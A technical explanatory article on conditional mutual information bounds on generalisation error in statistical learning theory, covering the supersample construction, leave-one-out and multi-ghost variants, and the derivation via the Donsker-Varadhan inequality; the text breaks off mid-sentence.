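# Conditional mutual information bounds on generalisation, and their use in estimating quantities from a trained model

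## The gap between training performance and true performance

Conditional mutual information (CMI) bounds are inequalities in statistical learning theory, which studies when a model fitted to a sample of data will also perform well on new data. A model usually performs better on its training examples than on new ones, and CMI bounds limit the difference. The examples are drawn in pairs, with one of each pair used for training, and the bound depends on how well an observer could tell from the finished model which one was used. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) introduced these bounds because an older kind, based on the information a model carries about its whole training set, fails on some very easy problems.

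### Training loss and population loss

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) uses medical records as a simple example. Each record holds two biological markers and a label stating whether the person has a certain disease. A learning algorithm (a "learner") takes n such records, the training set, and returns a model, which here is a rule that predicts the disease from the two markers. A loss function scores the rule on one record, giving 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The training loss is the average over the n training records. The population loss is the expected loss on a new record from the same distribution, which we cannot compute directly because we do not know the distribution. The generalisation gap is the population loss minus the training loss. Predicting the disease in patients from a different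 hospital or population is a separate problem, because their records may follow another distribution.

Suppose 30% of people have the disease, and a learner stores its training records. It returns the stored label for any record it has stored and "no disease" for any other. If the markers vary continuously, no new record will match a stored one exactly. The training loss is then 0 and the population loss is 0.3, so the gap is 0.3 however many records the learner stores.

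If someone fixes a rule before collecting any data, its losses on the n records are independent draws whose mean is the population loss. Their average may be too high or too low in a given sample, but it is unbiased. This no longer holds when the algorithm picks the rule because it did well on those same records, since chance features of the sample that lower the rule's loss also make the algorithm more likely to pick it. The training loss therefore tends to be lower than the population loss. The average loss on fresh records is unbiased because the choice of rule doesn't depend on them.

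The gap can be surprisingly large. If 1,000 rules each assign labels by their own coin flips, every rule has a population loss of 0.5. When all of them are scored on the same 100 records, the best will have a training loss of about 0.34, but it will average 0.5 on another 100 records.

Data analysts meet the same bias outside machine learning. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2016) describes an analyst who correlates the expression of 2,000 genes with weight change in 1,000 people and reports the gene with the highest correlation. Replications tend to find a smaller correlation. In the paper's general set-up, an analyst has m possible estimates φ₁, …, φₘ, each with a true value μᵢ, and a rule T for selecting which to report, which may depend on the data. The bias is the expected value of φ_T − μ_T. Training fits this description if the estimates are the training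 losses of the available models and the selection rule is the learning algorithm. Because the algorithm selects for low loss and the analyst for high correlation, both results tend to be too optimistic.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

These bounds use four ideas from information theory to measure how much the choice depends on the noise. The logarithms are natural, so information is measured in nats. One bit equals log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

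The entropy H(X) of a discrete random variable X is the expected value of log(1/p(X)), where p(x) is the probability of the outcome x. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 0.69 nats, a uniform choice among 1,000 options has log 1,000 ≈ 6.91 nats, and a certain outcome has 0.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence D(P‖Q) compares two distributions by averaging, over outcomes drawn from P, the log of the ratio of each outcome's probability under P to its probability under Q. If P is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and Q is a fair coin, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Swapping the coins gives 0.51 nats, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite when P can produce an outcome that Q never does.

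Mutual information I(X; Y) is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent with the same marginal distributions. For discrete variables it equals H(X) − H(X|Y), the amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X on average. If X is a fair coin flip and Y is a report of the result, I(X; Y) is 0.69 nats when the report is always correct, 0.37 when it is wrong 10% of the time, and 0 when it is independent of X.

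By the data-processing inequality, if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), so processing Y cannot create information about X. *Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017) gives the short proof. Under this condition, I(X; Y) equals I(X; Z) plus the information that Y still holds about X once Z is known, which can't be negative. For example, passing the noisy coin report through a second channel with the same 10% error cuts its information about the coin from 0.37 nats to 0.22. Similarly, a trained model's rounded parameters, or its predictions on a fixed list of inputs, carry no more information about the training set than the model itself.

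### Bounds that depend only on the class of models

The classical theory bounds the gap using uniform convergence, without measuring information. Uniform convergence means that, with enough examples and with high probability, the training loss of every model in the class is close to its population loss, whatever the data distribution. The gap is then small whichever model the algorithm chooses.

For rules that answer yes or no, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension determines when this happens. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. One-dimensional thresholds, for example, are rules of the form "disease if the marker is at least k". A threshold can label a single patient either ill or healthy, but given two patients, no threshold can label the one with the lower marker ill and the one with the higher marker healthy, so the VC dimension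 of thresholds is 1. On 100 distinct marker values, thresholds can produce only 101 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, so they can fit very little noise.

Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds*, state the resulting guarantee. For a class of VC dimension d, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class has a training loss within

√( C (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

of its population loss, where C is a universal constant. A class has the uniform convergence property exactly when d is finite, and the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to d.

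This guarantee covers even the worst model in the class and the worst data distribution, which makes it loose in ordinary cases. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) gives the example of deep networks trained on labels unrelated to the inputs. Such a network can still reach a small training loss, but the gap is large. Any bound that depends only on the class must cover this case, so it cannot be small for the same network trained on sensible labels. Uniform stability, another classical approach, does depend on the algorithm. It requires that removing one training example never changes the loss at any point by more than some β. This must hold for every possible training set, however unlikely, so the requirement also does not depend on the data distribution.

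### The bound by mutual information

Mutual information depends on the class, the algorithm and the distribution at once. Write Z for the training set of n independent examples and W for the model that the algorithm returns. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, assume that the loss of each fixed model on a random example is sub-Gaussian with parameter s. This means that the loss minus its mean, X, satisfies log E[exp(tX)] ≤ t²s²/2 for every t. A loss between a and b always qualifies, with s = (b − a)/2. Then

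|expected generalisation gap| ≤ √( 2s² I(W; Z) / n ),

and for losses between 0 and 1 the right-hand side is √( I(W; Z) / (2n) ). The proof compares the real situation with an imaginary one in which model and data are independent, and the mutual information is the price of the comparison. Russo and Zou had proved a version for finitely many models, with the information between the choice and the list of all training losses in place of I(W; Z). By the data-processing inequality their quantity is never larger, but I(W; Z) is often much easier to evaluate.

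The 1,000 coin-flip rules are a best case for the bound. By symmetry, each rule is equally likely to be chosen, so the information is at most log 1,000 ≈ 6.91 nats. With n = 100, the bound is 0.19 and the true gap is about 0.16. Russo and Zou also consider an analyst who picks at random among the top m₀ of m estimates. This randomness makes the choice depend less on the noise, which lowers both the gap and the bound. For the top 100 of the 1,000 rules, the information falls to log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats and the bound to 0.11, against a true gap near 0.09.

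The bound shrinks to zero whenever I(W; Z) grows more slowly than n, and it becomes vacuous once I(W; Z) reaches 2n nats. If the model is chosen from a finite set of k models, I(W; Z) is at most log k. This limit is of little help for large models. A million parameters of 16 bits each allow up to 11 million nats, so using this limit alone, the bound is vacuous below 5.5 million examples.

The bound also holds only on average over training sets, so the gap can still be large on rare ones. Bassily and colleagues construct a learner whose training loss is always zero and whose output carries a bounded amount of information about the training set, however large its size n. With probability at least 1/n, the learner's population loss is still at least one half.

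### Infinite information from a harmless learner

The more serious problem arises with continuous data. If we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into k equal bins, knowing which bin contains a uniformly random point gives log k nats of information about the point. An exact copy of the point identifies its bin for every k, and log k grows without limit, so the copy gives infinitely many nats.

Now let the learner output the mean of n points drawn uniformly from that interval, and let the loss be the squared distance between the mean and a point. If v is the variance of one point, the expected loss is v + v/n on a new point and v − v/n on a training point. The gap is 2v/n, which is 1/(6n) here, or 0.0017 for 100 points. Yet the mean is an exact function of continuous data, so I(W; Z) is infinite and the bound is vacuous. CMI is finite for this learner, though as large as CMI can be. Bu and colleagues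 work out the same case for Gaussian data in d dimensions with variance σ² in each, where the gap is exactly 2σ²d/n and the mutual information is again infinite. The mutual information is also infinite for the learner that stores its records, so the bound is the same for both learners even though the storing learner's gap never shrinks.

This matters little for a single number on a computer, where every number has finitely many digits. A mean stored in 64 bits carries at most 44 nats of information, which gives a bound of 0.47 at n = 100 and 0.047 at n = 10,000. Xu and Raginsky suggest deliberately rounding the model to a grid with spacing of about 1/√n, so that the information grows only with the number of dimensions and the log of n. A finite bound may still be far from the true gap. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (Lu, Frey and colleagues, 2026) uses the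 mean of n coin flips as a test case. For a fair coin and n = 100, the mean has an entropy of about 3.0 nats, so the bound is 0.12, while the true gap is 0.005.

Bu and colleagues fix the problem another way, by replacing the information about the whole training set with the information about each example separately. For the mean of one-dimensional Gaussian data, this is ½ log(n/(n − 1)) nats per example, or roughly 1/(2n). No single example can be recovered from the mean of many, even though the whole training set determines that mean exactly.

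### Thresholds

Rounding is not always possible. Suppose the learner must be proper, meaning that it returns a member of the class, and consistent, meaning that it makes no mistakes on the training set whenever some member of the class makes none. For thresholds on a finite domain of N ordered points, Bassily and colleagues proved that every such learner, randomised or not, has some data distribution on which I(W; Z) is at least of order log log N / n². *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning* (Nachum, Shafer and Yehudayoff, 2018) improved this lower bound to order log log N for every sample size of at least two.

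The argument is easiest to follow for a deterministic learner. Each training set consists of many copies of the lowest point, labelled 0, plus a point i labelled 0 and a higher point j labelled 1. A proper and consistent learner must place its threshold above i and no higher than j. If these thresholds are written in a table with a row for each i and a column for each j, some row or column must contain about log N different thresholds. The proof repeatedly doubles the domain. At each doubling, the lower half has a row with many different thresholds and the upper half has a column with many. The threshold where they cross lies in one of the halves, so it adds a new value to the row or column from the other half. If a row has the log N different thresholds, a distribution that puts most of its weight on the lowest point, some on that row's i, and the rest evenly on values of j that give different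 thresholds will sometimes produce exactly these training sets. When it does, the threshold reveals which of roughly log N points was drawn, which is about log log N nats of information.

The original factor of 1/n² came from the small chance of drawing such a training set in the right order. Nachum and colleagues noticed that shuffling the examples before training never increases the information, so the order can be ignored. They also combined d threshold problems to obtain classes of VC dimension d in which, for every proper and consistent learner, there is a distribution that makes the information at least of order d log log(N/d).

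The growth is very slow. For a domain of 2⁶⁴ points, log log N is only 3.8, so the theorem alone matters little at any realistic size. It does rule out a single guarantee for all domains, and on an infinite domain the information has no finite limit. The VC bound for thresholds, by contrast, does not depend on the domain's size. Some algorithms do worse than the theorem requires. Steinke and Zakynthinou note that the most natural threshold learners have infinite mutual information under any continuous distribution. For instance, a learner that returns the smallest marker value among the ill patients reveals a data point exactly. They add that larger classes such as half-spaces and neural networks contain thresholds and so inherit the problem.

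The bad distribution depends on the learner, and the result does not apply to a learner that knows the input distribution in advance. Bassily and colleagues show that, for any class of VC dimension d, such a learner can return an approximately correct model with information of order d log n. They left open whether an improper learner, or one that tolerates some training errors, could avoid the result without that knowledge.

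Steinke and Zakynthinou trace the failures to how mutual information measures what is revealed. Revealing one data point does almost no harm to generalisation, but the mutual information increases with every digit of that point. Whether a given record was in the training set is a yes-or-no question, so the answer carries at most log 2 nats, however many digits the record has.

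## The paired sample and the definition of conditional mutual information

Steinke and Zakynthinou turn this yes-or-no question into a definition by pairing every training example with another example. They draw 2n independent examples from the data distribution and arrange them in n pairs, which form the supersample Z̃. They then flip a fair coin for each pair. The results U = (U₁, …, Uₙ) are the selection bits, where Uᵢ = 0 selects the first example of pair i for the training set and Uᵢ = 1 selects the second. The learner trains on the n selected examples and returns a model W. It has no access to the selection bits or the other n examples, which are called ghost examples.

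The coin flips are independent of the examples' contents, so the training set still consists of n independent draws. The model is not trained on the ghost examples, so its expected loss on them is the population loss. They don't have to be collected, because the supersample exists only in the analysis. Vapnik and Chervonenkis used ghost examples in this way in their 1971 work on uniform convergence.

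Here is a supersample for n = 3. Each record holds one marker value and a diagnosis.

| Pair | First example | Second example | Selection bit | Training example | Ghost example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1, healthy | 6.4, ill | 1 | 6.4, ill | 2.1, healthy |
| 2 | 7.3, ill | 3.0, healthy | 1 | 3.0, healthy | 7.3, ill |
| 3 | 8.8, ill | 5.2, ill | 0 | 8.8, ill | 5.2, ill |

The threshold learner that returns the smallest marker value among the ill patients in its training set returns 6.4 here. Suppose an observer knows how the learner works and sees this output and all six records, but not the coins. The record with 6.4 must have been in the training set, which reveals coin 1. The record with 5.2 cannot have been in it, because the learner would then have returned 5.2, so the observer also knows coin 3. Coin 2 stays unknown, because the output would be 6.4 with either record of pair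 2.

### Definition and range

CMI measures how much the observer learns about the coins on average:

CMI = I(W; U | Z̃).

Conditional mutual information (CMI) is the mutual information between the model and the coins for a fixed supersample, averaged over supersamples. It depends on the learner and the data distribution but not on any loss function. Steinke and Zakynthinou also define a distribution-free CMI, which replaces the average with the maximum over supersamples.

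In the example, the three coins have eight equally likely outcomes. The learner returns 5.2 for four of them, 6.4 for two, and 7.3 and 8.8 for one each. Because the learner is deterministic, the coins determine its output, and the information equals the entropy of that output, which is 1.21 nats (1.75 bits). No other three pairs give more information, so 1.21 nats is the distribution-free CMI of this learner at n = 3. If 30% of people are ill and no two marker values coincide, the average information over supersamples is 0.79 nats.

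CMI lies between 0 and n log 2, because mutual information is never negative and cannot exceed the entropy of the coins, which is log 2 for each of the n flips whatever the supersample contains. Conditioning on the supersample therefore caps the information from each example at one bit. A learner that ignores its data has a CMI of 0, and one that stores continuous records has a CMI of n log 2. A learner that always outputs only the first of its 100 records has a CMI of 0.69 nats, even when its unconditional mutual information is infinite. The threshold learner also returns a value from a single record, but it can reveal more than one bit, because returning the smallest value shows which lower values were missing from the training sample.

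A CMI at the cap does not prove that a learner overfits. A learner that outputs the mean of n continuous measurements reaches the cap, because the 2ⁿ possible training sets almost surely have 2ⁿ different means. An observer could recover the coins by comparing the model with every one of these means, which would take about 10³⁰ comparisons for 100 pairs. The definition sets no limit on the observer's computing time, so a real attacker may learn far less than CMI allows.

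CMI is an average, so it can also be low when a learner occasionally fails badly. If a learner memorises its whole training set in 1% of runs and returns a fixed model in the rest, its CMI is about 1% of the cap.

### Guessing one coin

Take a single pair and let T be anything that the observer sees, such as the model itself or one of its predictions. Write P₀ and P₁ for the distributions of T when the coin is 0 and when it is 1. The coin is fair, so the overall distribution of T is the mixture M = (P₀ + P₁)/2. For coin value u and output t, the joint probability divided by the product of the marginals is Pᵤ(t)/M(t), so averaging its log gives

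I(T; U) = ½ D(P₀‖M) + ½ D(P₁‖M).

The right-hand side is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between P₀ and P₁. It is 0 when the two distributions are equal and log 2 when they do not overlap, in which case the observer can always determine the coin's value.

Suppose T records whether the model is wrong on the first example of the pair. It is wrong 5% of the time if it trained on that example and 25% of the time if it did not. The mixture is wrong 15% of the time, the two KL divergences are 0.051 and 0.034 nats, and the information is their average, 0.042 nats, or about 6% of the maximum for one coin. The observer's best strategy is to guess "training example" when the model is right and "ghost" when it is wrong, which succeeds 60% of the time. If every pair behaved like this one, the training and population losses would be 5% and 25%. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Exactly Tight Information-theoretic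 Generalization Bounds via Binary Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, use a divergence of this kind to connect the two losses directly.

This guessing game is a form of membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a given record was in a model's training data. *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* (Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues, 2020) formalises the connection using Fano's inequality, which limits how accurate any guess can be when the information is small. If CMI is 0.1 nats per pair, applying the inequality to each coin shows that no observer can guess more than about 72% of the coins correctly on average.

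The information about each coin separately can add up to less than the total. Suppose every record has an ID number, each pair contains one odd and one even ID, and the learner publishes only whether the sum of its training IDs is odd. With two or more pairs, the observer then learns nothing about any one coin, but learns one bit about all the coins together. The separate amounts can never add up to more than CMI, because the coins are independent.

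### Processing the model afterwards

Suppose someone computes V from the trained model W, perhaps with fresh randomness but without using the training data again. For a fixed supersample, the coins determine the training set, the learner produces W from that set, and V depends on the coins only through W. The data-processing inequality then gives I(V; U) ≤ I(W; U). Averaging both sides over supersamples shows that the CMI of the whole procedure is at most the CMI of the learner. Taking the largest value on each side instead gives the same inequality for the distribution-free version.

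A bound on a learner's CMI therefore also applies to anything later computed from the model alone. For example, if a hospital publishes only whether the threshold in the example is above 6, the information falls from 1.21 to 0.69 nats, because the answer reveals only coin 3. The later computation can also use the whole supersample, since the observer already has it, so the bound covers the model's predictions and losses on all 2n examples. Steinke and Zakynthinou contrast CMI with uniform stability, which is defined for a particular loss function and lacks this post-processing property.

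The guarantee no longer applies when a later step uses the training data again. If two algorithms run separately on the same data with independent randomness, the CMI of their combined output is at most the sum of their CMIs. This bound can fail when the second algorithm also receives the first one's output. Suppose the first algorithm outputs a checksum of its 100 training records, which has 1,000 equally likely values and so reveals at most 6.91 nats. The second takes the records and a number, and outputs all the records if their checksum equals the number. For any number fixed in advance, the two match in one run out of 1,000 on average, and the second algorithm's CMI is about 0.07 nats. If the number is the first algorithm's output, they always match, and the combined output reveals 69.3 nats.

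### The link to unconditional mutual information

Haghifam and colleagues' 2020 paper also shows exactly how CMI relates to the unconditional mutual information I(W; Z). The supersample and the coins together determine the training set Z, and the model depends on them only through Z. So I(W; Z) equals the information that W carries about the supersample and the coins together, which splits into two parts:

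I(W; Z) = I(W; Z̃) + I(W; U | Z̃).

The second part is CMI, so CMI never exceeds I(W; Z). The first part is the information the model contains about the 2n examples as a group, regardless of which ones the learner used. For the mean of 100 fair coin flips, the total is 3.03 nats, of which 0.35 are about the 200 values in the supersample and 2.68 are about which of them the learner used. For the mean of continuous measurements, the first part is infinite, and conditioning on the supersample removes it.

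A supersample may also hold more than two candidates for each place in the training set. Haghifam and colleagues show that, with c candidates per place, CMI is at most n log c. They also show that CMI approaches I(W; Z) as c grows if the learner chooses from a finite set of models. For a learner that copies one continuous record, CMI is log c nats, which grows without limit as c increases, and I(W; Z) is infinite.

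### Holding out one example

Two groups independently proposed a smaller supersample in 2022. It has n + 1 examples. One is removed at random, and the model is trained on the other n. Rammal, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *On Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information For Generalization*, measure how much information the trained model contains about which example was removed. There are only n + 1 possibilities, so the information is at most log(n + 1), or 4.62 nats for n = 100. Computing it for one supersample requires n + 1 versions of the training set, instead of the 2ⁿ from n coin flips.

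Each example here has a probability of n/(n + 1) of being in the training set, rather than 1/2. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, give the matching form of the Jensen-Shannon identity, which weights the two distributions by the probabilities of membership and non-membership. At n = 100, a single example's membership has an entropy of only 0.056 nats, so no output can reveal more than that about it.

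Deterministic training is also a problem for this version. If each choice of removed example gives even slightly different parameters, the parameters identify the removed example and the information reaches its maximum. Rammal and colleagues therefore add random noise to the parameters before measuring the information.

Haghifam, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Generalization via Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information*, describe a more deliberate case. When a gap separates the marker values of healthy and ill patients, a learner can place its threshold anywhere in the gap without making a training error, so it can encode its entire training set in the threshold's digits. An observer who has the supersample can name the missing example with certainty, even though any threshold that fits the training data has a population loss of order 1/n. This example led them to measure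 the supersample losses instead of the model.

Removing a single example can also give a poor bound for a very simple learner. If the learner computes the mean of fair coin flips, the model and the supersample together reveal the missing flip, which is about 0.69 nats of information for any n. Lu and colleagues find that the leave-one-out bound settles near 0.59 as n grows, even though the true gap shrinks to zero, because the bound does not divide the information by n.

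### Holding out m examples

Lu and colleagues define a family that includes these designs. They draw n + m examples, divide them into b equal blocks, and select n/b training examples at random from each block. The other m examples are ghosts. In their illustration, n = 6, m = 4 and b = 2, so there are two blocks of five and the learner trains on three examples from each. This allows 100 different training sets, compared with 210 if the learner could train on any six of the ten.

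The blocks therefore matter as well as the number of ghosts. Even with m = n, a single block does not reproduce the paired design, as Xu and colleagues point out for selection from one pool. With six examples, choosing one from each of three pairs allows 8 training sets, while choosing any three allows 20.

Lu and colleagues' bound measures the information about the selection within each block, given only the examples in that block. Several earlier bounds for losses between 0 and 1 are special cases:

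| Ghost examples (m) | Blocks (b) | What the observer has to identify | Earlier bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | n | The training example in each pair, taken separately | Paired bound for individual coins |
| 1 | 1 | The one missing example | Leave-one-out bound |
| Unlimited | 1 | The n training examples in one large pool | Xu and Raginsky's bound |
| Unlimited | n | The one training example in each of n large pools | Bu and colleagues' bound for individual examples |

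The last two rows again require a finite set of models. The reason, as before, is that the information about the selection equals the information about the training examples minus the information about the pool. Replacing one example in the pool changes the probability of any given model by at most n/(n + m). This bound becomes negligible as m grows, so the pool alone gives almost no information about which model the learner will return. The subtracted term therefore goes to zero, leaving the unconditional mutual information.

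The mean of 100 fair coin flips is an example of this with a single block. The information rises from 0.69 nats at m = 1 to 2.68 at m = 100 and 2.98 at m = 900, with a limit of 3.03. The bound still improves, from 0.59 to 0.16 and 0.13 at the same values of m, with a limit of 0.12, because the factor that multiplies the information falls faster than the information rises. A design with a smaller information value therefore does not necessarily have a tighter bound.

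Since the ghost examples are imaginary, an analyst can choose m and b freely without changing the learner. For the mean of Gaussian data, Lu and colleagues held out one example from every block of three and obtained a tighter bound than either the paired bound for individual coins or Bu and colleagues' bound. They give no efficient way to find the best m and b in general.

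## Deriving the bound: change of measure and sub-Gaussian moments

For any loss between 0 and 1, Steinke and Zakynthinou proved that

|expected generalisation gap| ≤ √( 2·CMI / n ).

The proof compares the coins that chose the training set with a second set flipped after training. The new coins label one example of each pair "training" and the other "ghost", but the model doesn't depend on them, so the two average losses are equal in expectation under these labels. Under the real labels, the losses can differ in expectation only because the model depends on the real coins, and CMI measures that dependence. The proof therefore combines a change of measure, which moves from one set of coins to the other, with an estimate of how far apart the two average losses can be by chance. Hellström and colleagues show that many proofs in this field share this modular structure, and later papers have replaced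 one part or the other.

### The Donsker-Varadhan bound

Let P and Q be two distributions on the same set, and let f be any function on that set. The Donsker-Varadhan bound limits the average of f under P by a calculation under Q:

E_P[f] ≤ D(P‖Q) + log E_Q[exp(f)].

To prove it, reweight Q by exp(f). The new distribution R gives each outcome x the probability Q(x)·exp(f(x)) / E_Q[exp(f)]. Putting R into the definition of the KL divergence gives

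D(P‖R) = D(P‖Q) − E_P[f] + log E_Q[exp(f)].

A KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least 0, which proves the bound. Equality holds exactly when P = R, that is, when f equals log(P/Q) plus a constant.

The bound also holds for tf, where t is any positive number. Dividing by t gives

E_P[f] ≤ ( D(P‖Q) + log E_Q[exp(tf)] ) / t,

and we may choose the t that makes the right-hand side smallest. Take the coin that lands heads 90% of the time as P and a fair coin as Q, with a divergence of 0.37 nats, and let f be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The true average under P is 0.9. The bound gives 0.99 at t = 1 and 0.94 at t = 5. At t = log 9 ≈ 2.2 it gives exactly 0.9, because tf then differs from log(P/Q) only by a constant.

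### Real coins and redrawn coins

Fix a supersample. For a model w and coins u, let dᵢ(w) be the loss of w on the second example of pair i minus its loss on the first, and let

g(w, u) = (1/n) Σ (−1)^uᵢ dᵢ(w).

This is the average ghost loss minus the average training loss when the coins u decide which example has which label.

Let P be the joint distribution of the model W and the real coins U. The model was not trained on the ghost examples, so averaging g over both P and the supersamples gives the expected generalisation gap. Let Q be the distribution of the same model together with freshly flipped coins. By definition, the divergence D(P‖Q) is the mutual information between W and U for this supersample, and its average over supersamples is CMI.

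Under Q, pair i contributes dᵢ or −dᵢ with equal probability, whatever the model is. The mean of g is therefore 0, and we only need to bound its exponential moment. Hoeffding's lemma states that a variable X with mean 0 and values between a and b satisfies log E[exp(tX)] ≤ t²(b − a)²/8. Each loss difference lies between −1 and 1, so the bound for one pair is t²/2. We can also show this directly by comparing power series term by term, which gives cosh(td) ≤ exp(t²d²/2) ≤ exp(t²/2), where cosh(td) is the average of exp(td) and exp(−td).

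The coins are independent, so the exponential moments of the n pairs multiply. Each pair has a weight of 1/n in g, which gives

log E_Q[exp(tg)] ≤ n · t²/(2n²) = t²/(2n).

In other words, g is sub-Gaussian with parameter 1/√n. The Donsker-Varadhan bound, averaged over supersamples, becomes

expected gap ≤ CMI/t + t/(2n).

The bound is smallest at t = √(2n·CMI), where the two terms are equal and sum to √(2·CMI/n). Repeating the argument with −g gives the same bound on the size of a negative gap.

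With n = 10,000 and CMI = 50 nats, the best t is 1,000. Each term is 0.05, so the gap is at most 0.1. If a classifier is wrong on an average of 3% of its training examples, it is wrong on an average of at most 13% of new ones.

Choosing t separately for each supersample can tighten the bound slightly. Suppose the mutual information is zero for half of the supersamples and 100 nats for the other half. CMI is still 50 nats, but the separate bounds average 0.071 instead of 0.1. Haghifam and colleagues use this refinement, taking the square root before averaging over supersamples.

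### When the bound is informative

At the largest possible CMI, n log 2, the bound equals √(2 log 2) ≈ 1.18, although a gap between losses in [0, 1] cannot exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only when CMI is less than n/2 nats (0.5 nats per pair), which is 72% of the maximum.

The bound guarantees a generalisation gap of at most ε only if the CMI is at most ε²n/2. For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.5 nats in total, less than a learner reveals by publishing a single continuous training record.

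The unconditional bound for the same losses is √(I(W; Z)/(2n)). CMI never exceeds I(W; Z), but the CMI bound has a larger constant, so it is smaller only when 2·CMI/n < I(W; Z)/(2n), that is, when CMI is less than a quarter of I(W; Z). Hellström and Durisi (2020), in *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density*, state the condition as I(W; Z̃) > 3·CMI, which is equivalent because I(W; Z) = I(W; Z̃) + CMI.

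The larger constant comes from the ghost examples. The unconditional proof compares the training loss with the population loss, which is fixed, so each example contributes a variable with a range of 1. In the paired proof, each pair contributes a difference with a range of 2, which doubles the sub-Gaussian parameter. Haghifam and colleagues use more than two candidates for each place in the training set and obtain a refined bound that approaches the unconditional one as the number of candidates grows, if the set of models is finite.

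For the mean of 100 fair coin flips, CMI is nearly as large as I(W; Z), and the CMI bound is 0.23, almost twice the unconditional bound of 0.12. For a learner that outputs its first training record, the CMI bound is the smaller of the two if the record has N ≥ 13 equally likely values. In this case I(W; Z) is log N, while CMI is (1 − 1/N) log 2, because the two records of a pair are identical with probability 1/N. For a 64-bit record and n = 100, the CMI bound is 0.12 and the unconditional bound is 0.47.

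### A learner that stores k records

The bound can be far from the true gap even when we know CMI exactly. Consider a learner that stores the training records in positions 1 to k. Its model gives the correct label for a stored record and no label for any other, which counts as an error. If the records are continuous, the population loss is 1 and the training loss is 1 − k/n, so the gap is k/n. The model reveals the first k coins and nothing about the others, so CMI is k log 2 and the bound is √(2(k/n) log 2).

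For n = 10,000:

| Stored records (k) | CMI in nats | True gap | Square-root bound | Bound with the actual loss differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 0.00012 |
| 100 | 69 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| 2,500 | 1,733 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 6,931 | 1 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

The last column shows where the bound becomes loose. In pairs k + 1 to n the model is wrong on both examples, so the loss difference is 0 and redrawing the coin has no effect, but Hoeffding's lemma allows for a difference of 1 in every pair. If we use the actual differences, the exponential moment is at most exp(kt²/(2n²)), and the best t gives a bound of 1.18·k/n.

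The remaining 18% comes from replacing cosh(t) with exp(t²/2). Without that replacement, the bound is k(log 2 + log cosh(t/n))/t, which tends to k/n as t grows, so the Donsker-Varadhan step loses nothing for this learner. Nearly all the excess comes from treating every squared loss difference as 1, which loosens the bound most when the two losses in most pairs are similar.

### Absolute and squared gaps

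The expected gap can be small because large positive and negative gaps cancel. To rule this out, Steinke and Zakynthinou bound the expected absolute gap by √(2(CMI + log 2)/n). This holds because the exponential moment of |g| is at most the sum of those of g and −g. With a CMI of 50 nats and 10,000 examples, the log 2 term raises the bound only from 0.100 to 0.101.

They also bound the expected squared gap by

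(3·CMI + 2) / n.

This requires the exponential moment of g² under redrawn coins. For a standard normal N, the average of exp(aN) is exp(a²/2), so exp(tg²) is the average of exp(√(2t)·N·g) over N. For each fixed N, Hoeffding's estimate bounds the average over the coins by exp(tN²/n). The average of this bound over N is 1/√(1 − 2t/n) for t below n/2. The Donsker-Varadhan bound at t = n/3 then gives (3·CMI + 1.5 log 3)/n. The 2 comes from rounding up 1.5 log 3 ≈ 1.65. A corollary later in the paper prints log 3 ≈ 1.10 instead, but the derivation does not support the smaller constant.

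In the running example, the bound on the squared gap is 0.0152, so the root-mean-square gap is at most 0.123. By Markov's inequality, the gap exceeds 0.3 in at most 17% of runs and 0.5 in at most 6%.

### Unbounded losses

Squared error and many other losses are unbounded, but the proof still works for them because only the coins are random once the supersample is fixed. Each pair's signed difference then takes two values, d and −d, and the inequality cosh(td) ≤ exp(t²d²/2) holds however large d is. Averaging over supersamples then requires a finite second moment.

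Let Δ(z₁, z₂) be the largest difference between the losses that any single model can have on the examples z₁ and z₂. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that

|expected gap| ≤ √( 2·CMI·E[Δ(Z₁, Z₂)²] / n )

for two independent examples Z₁ and Z₂. They also give a cruder version that is often easier to check, √( 8·CMI·E[sup ℓ(w, Z)²] / n ), where the supremum is over all models w.

Suppose the examples are standard normal numbers, the model is a number between −1 and 1, and the loss is the squared distance between the model and an example. Then E[Δ²] is at most 21.0 and E[sup ℓ²] is 19.6. With 50 nats of conditional mutual information and 10,000 examples, the corresponding bounds are 0.46 and 0.88, respectively. For comparison, the model 0 has a population loss of 1. If the model can be any real number, both moments are infinite and neither bound applies, however small the conditional mutual information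 is. Hellström and Durisi remark that the moment can be proved finite only in very specific cases.

### Guarantees for a single run

Someone who trains one model wants a bound that holds for that model with, say, 99% probability. CMI alone cannot provide one. A learner that stores its whole training set with probability p, and otherwise returns a fixed model, has a CMI of only p·n log 2. At n = 10,000, a CMI of 50 nats is thus compatible with complete overfitting in 0.72% of runs, and no argument that uses only the CMI and n can rule this out. Markov's inequality, applied above, limits complete overfitting to 1.5% of runs, which is within about a factor of two of the best possible bound.

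Steinke and Zakynthinou conclude that, in general, CMI cannot guarantee a failure probability below about CMI/n. They add that many algorithms have high-probability guarantees for other reasons and that repeating an algorithm can almost always raise its chance of success.

Hellström and Durisi replace CMI with quantities that vary from run to run. The information density

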